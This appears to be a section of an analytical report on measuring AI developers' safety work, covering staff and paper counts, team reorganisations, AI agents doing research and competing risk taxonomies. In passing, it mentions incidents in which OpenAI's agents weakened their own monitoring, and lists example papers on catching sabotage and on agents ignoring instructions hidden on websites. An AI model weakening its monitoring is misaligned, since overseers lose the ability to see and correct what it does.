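A team with a narrow purpose can produce work that reduces several risks. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led until May 2024, worked on ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. This work addresses the risk the Report calls loss of control. Goldman writes that researchers on AGI safety also developed some of the most effective ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. Classifying these researchers by their team's purpose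 would put them all under malfunctions, while classifying them by how companies use their results would put some under malicious use.

McAleese gave each organisation a single technical category, which can hide differences in what its staff do. All 40 people at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, OpenAI's 15 under the safety of language models, and Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous research. None of these labels corresponds to one of the Report's categories, so sorting any of the 85 people would require more information about their work.

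People also divide their time between categories. A test engineer may spend Monday on whether a model helps hackers and Tuesday on whether it hides its abilities. Counting full-time equivalents handles this well if the proportions are known, but team pages and LinkedIn profiles don't list them. If 100 product engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they contribute ten full-time equivalents, but a count of full-time safety staff would include none of them.

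Companies have this information or could collect it by asking managers, but four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index did not answer its survey.

### Teams that change their names or disappear

A count by team also becomes unreliable when a company reorganises. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after Leike left. According to Kokotajlo, some remaining members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. A count based on the team's name would drop to zero and overstate the loss of safety staff.

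OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven members, whose task was to make sure the company's work benefited humanity. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, after 16 months, and moved its members to other parts of the company. The team's task was too broad for a coder to place in one category. Its former leader, Josh Achiam, is easier to place because he became "chief futurist", with the task of studying how the world will change in response to AI, which sounds like work on systemic risks. The count for systemic risks, the smallest category, could therefore rise by one because OpenAI closed a safety team.

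Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left. Such a merger may improve safety work if it brings safety researchers closer to the people who build models, but it also removes the boundary an outsider would use to count safety staff.

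In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, in July. OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Anyone counting safety staff that month would have had to choose between the two accounts, and the choice would have affected the counts for both malicious use and malfunctions, because tests for catastrophic risk cover weapons, hacking and loss of control.

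Job titles are no more stable than team names. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) gave Sharma's title as "Senior Safety Researcher", while Intelligibberish described Sharma as head of the Safeguards Research team. "Safeguards" suggests malicious use, while "safety" fits any category. Individual departures matter most in the smallest teams. If xAI has two or three safety staff, one resignation removes a half or a third of them.

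### Could job postings be coded instead?

A job posting has some advantages over a team page. It describes duties, carries a date and comes from the employer. Some postings are easy to categorize even without the team's name. For example, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, a job that belongs under malicious use.

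Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from a research group that tracks the industry, includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. Daily records let a coder count each posting once, on the day it opened. In monthly snapshots, a post that takes six months to fill would appear six times, and one that takes two weeks might not appear at all.

Nobody seems to have coded the archive by type of risk. The nearest attempts sorted postings by business function. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined open roles in early March at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In a year, sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson did not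 give a share for safety. OpenAI's 21 chip-development roles were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 open roles, about 50 of them in research. Even if all 50 were safety jobs, they would be a small sample to divide into three categories.

Another count, published on the anonymous website *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), sorted 3,156 roles at 25 developers into 14 categories in May, including "Trust & Safety". It listed 58 roles in that category at OpenAI, or about 9% of the company's openings by the site's percentages. The site attributes these roles to government contract requirements, not to OpenAI's mission. Job advertisements can't establish a motive like that, and many of the roles may well concern ordinary fraud and abuse.

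The breadth of a category affects these results as much as it affects a count of papers. The May website counted 60 hardware and silicon roles at OpenAI, nearly three times the 21 chip roles that Denain and Hutcheson counted two months earlier. But they counted 15 consumer device roles and seven robotics roles separately. OpenAI may also have advertised more jobs in between. Someone comparing the two numbers could easily report a hiring surge when the difference came largely from how the roles were grouped.

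Language models make it easier to sort job postings into categories. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used Claude Code to analyze the careers pages of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, then questioned most of the tool's findings. Since Claude Code is an Anthropic product, a comparison between Anthropic and its rivals would be more convincing if another company's model, or a person, had also categorized a sample of the same postings.

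Deciding which jobs count as safety work is harder than reading the postings. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* covers 69 roles at organisations devoted to AI safety and takes each posting from the employer's own hiring system. It keeps Anthropic's job board separate because most of the roles there aren't safety work. Anyone including Anthropic would have to go through the whole board and decide, for example, whether an engineer who maintains the company's monitoring software is a safety hire.

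A more basic limit is that job postings describe the people a company wants, and Denain and Hutcheson warn that they reveal little about the people it has. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. Suppose a developer has 90 people working on malicious use and ten on malfunctions, and advertises two jobs on malicious use and eight on malfunctions. Malfunctions would make up 80% of the postings, but if the company hired one new person for each job, malicious use would still account for 92 of 110 staff, or 84%.

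Postings could still help to answer the narrower question of where a company is adding people, but a coder would need to separate new jobs from replacements, and advertisements seldom mention that somebody has left. If OpenAI had advertised 14 vacancies to replace those who left its AGI-safety group, after departures left 16 people there in 2024, a chart of postings would have shown the vacancies as growth.

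### An invented developer with 200 safety staff

Suppose a developer opens its records and the coder knows exactly what everyone does. The developer has 200 people who might count as safety staff: 80 in safeguards, 50 in alignment and interpretability, 30 in evaluations, 25 on factuality and model behaviour, and 15 on economic and social impact. The evaluators split their time evenly between misuse and loss of control. The broadest count includes all 200.

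| Group | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment and interpretability | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Factuality and model behaviour | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Economic and social impact | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 15 |
| Share of 200 | 47.5% | 45% | 7.5% |

A sceptical coder could leave out the last two groups, treating factuality as product research and the economists as outside the safety staff. That leaves 160 people, of whom 95 (59%) work on malicious use and 65 (41%) on malfunctions. The share working on systemic risks falls from 7.5% to zero. Both counts are accurate, but they could lead readers to different conclusions about the same company.

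The totals also depend on how the coder handles the remaining groups. Each row of the next table shows the broad count with only one change.

| Change to the broad count | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks | Cross-category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.5% | 45% | 7.5% | 0% |
| All evaluators go under malicious use | 55% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| All evaluators go under malfunctions | 40% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
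| Safeguards staff spend a quarter of their time on accidental harm | 37.5% | 55% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Twenty interpretability researchers get a separate code | 47.5% | 35% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Alignment and interpretability move to general research, and the coder loses track of them | 63% | 27% | 10% | 0% |

Malicious use has the largest share of staff in four of the six rows, and malfunctions in the other two. Even with complete records, the ranking of these two categories is therefore unreliable unless the company can also say how people spend their time. The last row is the most troubling because the developer has changed only its organisation chart, yet the number of safety staff falls from 200 to 150, the share for malfunctions drops by 18 percentage points, and the share for systemic risks rises although nobody has joined that team of 15.

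Systemic risks stay at 10% or less in all six rows, because the 15 people who work on them form a separate group and the coder has no reason to move anyone in or out. A headcount is most reliable when a company has a separate team for a kind of risk. A company with economists spread across its product groups would therefore appear to do less on systemic risks than one with the same number in a single team.

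### When AI does part of the research

Using headcount to measure effort assumes that people do the work, and that assumption is weakening quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. The estimate covers all of the company's AI research, and the share within safety research could be higher or lower.

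OpenAI's researchers are also handing more work to AI. In October Epoch AI reported that their use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, had recently been doubling about once a month. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in half a year, far faster than any company could hire people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

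A headcount understates the total work by leaving out what AI does, and it also gets the shares wrong unless AI adds the same proportion of work in every category. There is little reason to expect that, because agents are more useful where a computer can check the result, such as code that finds a flaw in a model, than where someone must interview workers or decide whether an account belongs to a criminal or a student. Suppose agents at the invented developer do work equal to that of 100 extra people, all of it on malfunctions. The broad count by people would still be 47.5% for malicious use and 45% for malfunctions, but counting the agents' work would make it 32% and 63%.

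Those 100 extra people are an invented figure, and the real one is hard to measure. Agent hours are a poor substitute because some go into failed attempts and output that nobody reads. At the six agent hours per employee hour that Anthropic measured among its own staff, 200 people would count as 1,400, but few managers would say that seven times as much had been done. Spending on computing is biased differently, since it gives a large training experiment far more weight than a careful study of users that costs almost nothing to run.

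There is still a case for counting people, because someone has to choose which problems the agents work on, judge the results and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If people who can do this are scarcer than computing power, the number a company assigns to each risk remains a fair measure of its priorities. But headcount becomes a worse measure of how much research the company does, and it will get worse with each point that Anthropic adds to its 26%.

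## Would another classification measure developers' safety work better?

Some of the difficulty in counting papers and staff comes from the Report's categories, so a tally could use a scheme from another group of experts instead. Four are recent and detailed enough to try: a repository of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a European Union code of practice, a research agenda from a meeting in Singapore, and a report by a United Nations panel.

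Bengio, who chairs the Report, also co-chairs the UN panel, sat on the steering committee in Singapore and chaired a working group on the EU code. So the schemes probably differ more because the documents have different purposes than because their writers disagree about AI.

### MIT: one taxonomy of causes and one of domains

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications, and its journal version (2026) has 1,725 risks from 74. Some of these classifications list causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, and others list narrower hazards, such as poor training data. The researchers built two schemes because they could not fit both kinds into one.

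The causal taxonomy has three questions about each risk. The table gives the answers for the risks in the 2024 paper's database.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | AI 41%, people 39%, other 20% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 34%, no 35%, other 31% |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

A risk counts as intentional here if whoever or whatever was pursuing a goal expected the outcome, so an AI system can cause an intentional risk. People commit fraud intentionally, an AI system invents a court case unintentionally, and a misaligned agent commits sabotage intentionally. Two of the questions, whether a human or an AI caused the risk and whether it was intentional, therefore come close to separating malicious use, reliability and loss of control. They can't classify the incidents in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring,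 because nobody knows what the agents were pursuing.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains, which Slattery and colleagues divide into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Examples of subdomains | Nearest place in the 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups | No heading |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | Attacks under malicious use; no heading for privacy |
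| Misinformation | False or misleading information | Reliability |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks and weapons, fraud | Malicious use |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of autonomy | Human autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Job quality, concentration of power, environmental harm | Labour market; no heading for the rest |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals that conflict with people's, lack of robustness, lack of interpretability | Malfunctions |

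Most of the topics that the Report dropped have a clear place here, but the subdomains overlap. One covers dangerous capabilities, whether the harm comes from criminals, misaligned systems or failures, so a test of a model's hacking ability fits both there and under cyberattacks.

### The EU Code: four risks that companies must always assess

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Those that sign it must always assess four "systemic risks", in the EU's sense of risks of large-scale harm:

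- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with broad examples such as discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentrated power. But a tally that used only the four named risks would leave out research on jobs or emotional dependence. The Code lists discriminatory bias and unreliable performance as model tendencies that may give rise to a systemic risk, so classifying a paper on either would also require judging what harm might follow.

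The EU's short list also differs between documents. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) took four categories from the AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons risks and harmful bias. Only weapons risks appear in the same form among the Code's four categories. The Code's cyberattack and manipulation categories overlap with the Act's first two, and harmful bias is not on the Code's list.

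### Singapore: areas of research

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It sorts research by what researchers do:

1. Risk assessment includes testing models and studying their effects on society.
2. Development covers the making of trustworthy systems, from choosing training data to verifying the result.
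3. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when necessary.
4. Societal resilience prepares society for failures and misuse that nobody prevented.

In this scheme, an interpretability paper clearly belongs under verification, and a study of AI's effect on jobs belongs under risk assessment. Policy research is out of scope, so some work by developers' policy teams would have no place. The 2025 version had only three areas. Societal resilience was added because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention was insufficient, so even a scheme based on activities can change within a year.

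### The UN panel: seven domains of evidence

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) to assess the benefits and risks of non-military AI. Its 40 members organised their preliminary report, published in July, into seven domains: the science of AI; applications in fields such as health and education; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance and reliability.

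These domains suit a broad review for governments, but they would be a poor way to count developers' safety work. Cyberattacks, bias, loss of control and environmental harm all fall into one domain, so the count would not change if a developer moved all its bias researchers to work on loss of control. Fake sexual images of children come under child safety, while other deepfakes come mainly under democracy. Reliability shares a domain with regulation, and the panel discusses the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems both there and under security.

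### The same five tests for each scheme

Slattery and colleagues criticise existing classifications of AI risk for leaving gaps, having overlapping categories and being too complicated. The first two criticisms suggest testing whether every piece of safety work fits a category and whether it fits only one. A count over time also needs categories that stay fixed, a count of staff needs categories that match teams, and any count should separate the kinds of work that readers want to compare. The judgements in the table are approximate.

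| Scheme | Place for all work? | Only one place? | Fixed between editions? | Matches teams? | Separates work to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Report, 2026 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| MIT causes | Yes, using "other" | Yes | Apparently | No | Partly |
| MIT domains | Nearly | No | Nearly | Partly | Yes |
| EU Code's four risks | No | No | One edition | Partly | Partly |
| Singapore areas | Mostly | Mostly | No | Mostly | No |
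| UN domains | Mostly | No | One edition | No | No |

The MIT causal taxonomy does well on the first two tests partly because unclear cases can be coded as "other". Almost a third of the risks in the database are coded that way for intent. The share could be higher in a tally of papers, since papers on general methods often name no harm. Sources can also use different versions of the domain taxonomy. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, describes it as having 23 subdomains, while the current list has 24.

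The EU Code's list fits companies' safety frameworks better than it fits their teams. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored drew on the same four subjects. But an evaluation team may test for all four, and the Code gives no way to divide the team's time among them.

Schemes based on risk mostly fail to give each piece of work a single place, because one method can reduce several harms. They also fit teams poorly, since companies group people by skill. The Singapore areas and Delaney and colleagues' classification by approach do better on both tests, but they don't separate harms. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents and one that catches dangerous medical advice would both count as control. A funder couldn't tell from the total for control whether a company neglects biological weapons.

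The Singapore Consensus includes an index that relates the two kinds of list. For each of seven subjects, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control, the index lists the relevant research sections. The section on evaluating systems appears under five of the seven. Directions that are relevant to every subject, such as shared incident reporting, have their own group, much like the cross-category code.

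Other researchers have also paired lists of risks with lists of mitigations. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reports 76 experts' judgments of how well 27 measures would work against the AI Act's four risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, has a draft taxonomy of mitigations in addition to its taxonomies of risk.

### A record with two fields

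A tally could do the same by giving each paper two codes, one for the risk and one for the activity. The risk field would use the procedures described earlier and have seven codes: malicious use, reliability, bias, loss of control, undetermined malfunction, systemic risk and cross-category. The activity field would have six:

- assessment, for testing a model or measuring a harm;
- development, for training or designing a safer system;
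- interpretability;
- control, for filters, monitoring and intervention;
- resilience, for helping others to withstand failures and misuse;
- other, which would include policy research.

Five of these follow the Singapore areas, but interpretability is split from development. It made up almost a quarter of the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, and it can have its own team. Papers often involve two activities. The coder would choose the one that produced the main result, so a paper that builds a filter and tests it would count as control.

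The ten papers used earlier to compare counting rules had categories but no subjects. Here each has an invented subject that fits its category.

| Paper | Risk | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Training an agent to ignore instructions hidden on websites | Malicious use | Development |
| Testing whether a chatbot can talk victims into sending money | Malicious use | Assessment |
| Blocking requests for help with nerve agents | Malicious use | Control |
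| Training a model to admit that it doesn't know | Reliability | Development |
| Testing whether an applicant's gender changes a model's rating | Bias | Assessment |
| Reading a model's internal activity to catch sabotage | Loss of control | Interpretability |
| Measuring whether writing aids make opinions more uniform | Systemic risk | Assessment |
| Finding both hazardous knowledge and hidden behaviours inside a model | Cross-category | Interpretability |
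| Filtering both criminal requests and accidental bad advice | Cross-category | Control |
| Training a model to refuse criminals and obey honest users | Cross-category | Development |

Sorted by activity, three papers are on assessment, three on development, two on interpretability, two on control and none on resilience. The risk totals are the same as under a separate cross-category code, except that the three malfunction papers now have different codes. The plain categories would not show that the only paper on systemic risk measures a harm and doesn't try to reduce it.

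The second field doesn't determine how to divide the three cross-category papers between malicious use and malfunctions. Readers could apply another counting rule only if the coder also noted which risks each of those papers addresses. The problem would be larger for a developer that publishes mainly on methods, where the activity field would provide most of the information.

### The cost in time and agreement

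Coding each paper's activity as well as its risk should take only modest extra time, because the coder reads each paper only once. As an invented example, if a coder needs five minutes to read the start of a paper and choose a risk, and two more to choose an activity, two people coding 80 papers would need about 13 hours in total for the risk field alone and almost 19 for both. Training and settling disagreements would add to the extra time.

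Finding the papers can take longer than coding them. Slattery and colleagues used software that learns from people's choices and puts the most promising unread records first, so that they could stop before reading everything. The first model ranked one of four papers they already knew to be important several thousand places down the list, so they tried a second model, which brought it up almost at once. A developer has far fewer publications, but anyone who uses such software should check it against papers that ought to appear.

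Two coders will usually agree on a paper's whole record less often than on either field alone. If they agree on the risk for 80% of papers and on the activity for 85%, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on both for 68%. The figure could be anywhere from 65% to 80%, depending on how often they disagree on both fields for the same paper. A tally should therefore report a kappa for each field. Judging by the software-engineering study described earlier, adding codes need not lower kappa much.

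### What companies would have to disclose about staff

Outsiders can code papers without a company's help, but they can't code staff this way. For that, a company would have to publish:

- the full-time equivalents in each combination of risk and activity on a stated date;
- its rule for who counts, especially for product engineers and people who investigate accounts;
- how managers estimated the time of staff who work on several risks;
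- transfers between teams since the last count, so that a reorganisation doesn't look like a cut;
- a separate estimate of the work that AI agents did.

The hypothetical developer with 200 safety staff could report its evaluators in one line, as 30 people on assessment who spend half their time on malicious use and half on loss of control, so nobody would have to guess which category to put them in.

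Companies that sign the EU Code already prepare some related information. They commit to describing how they allocate responsibility for systemic risks, and to giving the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework containing this description. They also commit to staffing evaluations with people who know the risk in question, for instance through a doctorate or three years' work in the field. So a signatory should know which of its evaluators work on weapons and which on loss of control. But the description may not include headcounts, and giving it to the AI Office doesn't make it public. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists only five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index as signatories: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

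If xAI has two or three safety staff, publishing a table of all 42 combinations would also come close to identifying them, and an attacker might learn from it that nobody works on a particular threat. Companies could reasonably merge small groups in the public version and give the full table to a regulator or auditor.

### The case for keeping three categories

Legislators can remember three categories and officials can explain them briefly, but few people would read all of a table with 42 combinations. The Report's categories also have a ready audience in the governments whose nominees advise on the Report. Australia's government, for example, presents the findings on its website and names its representative on the panel (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*). A tally using the same categories would let officials compare the amount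 of research on each danger with a description of that danger they may already have read.

The small number of papers is another reason to prefer a scheme with few categories. If a developer publishes 60 papers a year, three categories would average 20 papers each, while the MIT repository's 24 subdomains would average 2.5, so one additional paper in a subdomain could look like a large increase.

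The familiarity of the Report's categories is a weaker advantage than it seems, because governments also know the EU Code, which is backed by a law, and the UN panel's domains. Those domains will probably become better known when the panel's next report informs a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The contents of the Report's categories have also changed, although the names are familiar, and "systemic risk" means something else to a European regulator.

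A coder who records detailed codes can also report totals for the three categories, adding up the reliability, bias, loss-of-control and undetermined codes to get malfunctions and listing cross-category work beside the totals. Readers can't work out who studied what from the three totals alone.
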